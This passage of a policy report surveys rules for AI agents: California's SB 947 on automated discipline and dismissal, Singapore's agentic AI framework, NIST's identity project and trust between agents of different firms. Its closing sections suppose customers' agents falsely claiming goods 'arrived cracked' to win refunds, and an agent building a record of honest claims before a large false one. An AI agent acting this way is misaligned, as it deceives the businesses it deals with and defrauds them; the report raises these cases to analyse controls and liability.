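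California has adopted a more specific test for employers. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids them to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it will bind employers from 1 July 2027.

If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person has to corroborate its output. That person may use the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files, a supervisor's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

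The employer must also tell the employee, in a separate written notice in plain language, that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. The notice must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

Andon Labs' agent Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker for lateness. If the law had applied, the people who reviewed the case would have had to check the attendance records or other evidence. If they had relied primarily on Luna, they would also have had to send the notice.

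Corroboration is a better standard than approval because it requires the reviewer to look at evidence. But the reviewer may use the same data as the system, so if a faulty clock recorded the worker as late, both could reach the same wrong answer. An employer might also avoid the notice by claiming the system was only one factor among several. The law partly addresses this by making the employer prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, that clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties cover discipline and termination, so lawyers may argue about whether it applies to every firing.

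The penalty is $500 per violation. If each unlawful firing counted as one violation, 20 of them would cost $10,000, which a large employer would barely notice. The risk of punitive damages and legal fees in a civil suit is a stronger deterrent. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law.

The governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Legislators narrowed the new bill during its passage by removing a provision for workers to sue for damages and replacing the right to a copy of 12 months of data with the right to a description, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

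### Official advice from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework deals with agents directly. It is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, and recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", including high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to approve.

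Applied literally, this would require approval for every refund and email the retailer sends, because IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Elsewhere the framework describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, which is far more practical for $40 refunds.

IMDA's advice on approvals fits the research well. It says requests should be short and give the context, and reviewers should be able to edit a complex plan as well as accept or reject it. It also says firms should train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent citing an outdated policy, and regularly audit whether the oversight works. IMDA doesn't specify how to audit oversight or what result would be good enough.

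The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The firm should record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Without these records, a firm may be able to prove that an agent made a payment but not who authorized it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that the project would aim to trace each action to the agent that took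 it and then to the person who delegated the authority. The concept paper is a proposal and sets no standard for firms to comply with.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Does it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Binding in the states that adopted it | Yes, if the agent makes a contract |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Bound only the two parties | A customer could cite it, but a court needn't follow it |
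| AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it deals with people in the EU |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Almost certainly not |
| SB 947 | Binding from 1 July 2027 | No, but it could cover a system that rates the reviewers |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Yes, if the retailer chooses to follow it |
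| NIST's concept paper | Proposal | It offers nothing to comply with yet |

### When the other side is also an agent

The retailer can set the rules for its own agent, but that isn't enough if a customer's shopping agent sends the complaint or a supplier's sales agent takes the order. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort these situations by how much governance the agents share. Australia's industry department funded the report, but it is an analysis with no legal force.

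Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. In "open environments", agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. As a firm moves from singular governance towards open environments, others hold more of the controls it needs.

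The retailer might trust another firm's agent because it knows the firm, because a third party vouches for the agent, or because the agent has behaved well so far. Each of these can fail:

- **Direct knowledge** works for a long-standing supplier, but the retailer can't get to know thousands of customers' agents. Even a familiar supplier may change its agent's model without telling anyone.
- **A third party's word** lets the retailer deal with strangers. A marketplace could test agents before admitting them, for example. But the retailer then depends on how good the tests are, and a marketplace that earns a fee from every agent has a reason to be lenient.
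- **Observed behaviour** needs no introduction, but an agent could make 50 honest claims for $20 and then a false one for $900. If its owner can register it again under a new name, a bad record also means very little.

The last problem is one reason identity standards matter. An agent's record is useful only if the retailer can tell that it is dealing with the same agent and can find the person or firm behind it.

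Some failures involve no agent with a bad record. Suppose 100 customers' agents, all built on the same model, find that the phrase "arrived cracked" gets a quick refund, and each claims $45 in one day. No customer exceeds their personal cap, and the extra $4,500 raises the day's refunds from the usual $20,000 to $24,500, just under the retailer's daily cap of $25,000. To find the pattern, the retailer would have to compare claims across customers, and even then it couldn't correct their agents. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments to appear across whole populations of agents.

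Liability is easiest to settle between firms that already have a contract. They can agree which orders need confirmation, who pays for errors and how long each will keep its logs, because neither firm's log is likely to show everything that happened. UETA can add a remedy if one firm breaks such an agreement. Suppose the supplier has promised that its system will query any order above 1,000 kettles, but the system processes the mistaken order for 6,000 without a query. If the retailer followed its part of the procedure and a query would have revealed the error, the retailer may be able to cancel the order.

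A customer's agent comes with no such contract. If the agent falsely claims that a kettle is cracked, the customer may never have read the claim, so accusing them of fraud could be unfair as well as hard to prove. The retailer would probably have a good case for getting its $45 back, but pursuing it would cost more than that. The retailer would do better to ask for the kettle before it pays.
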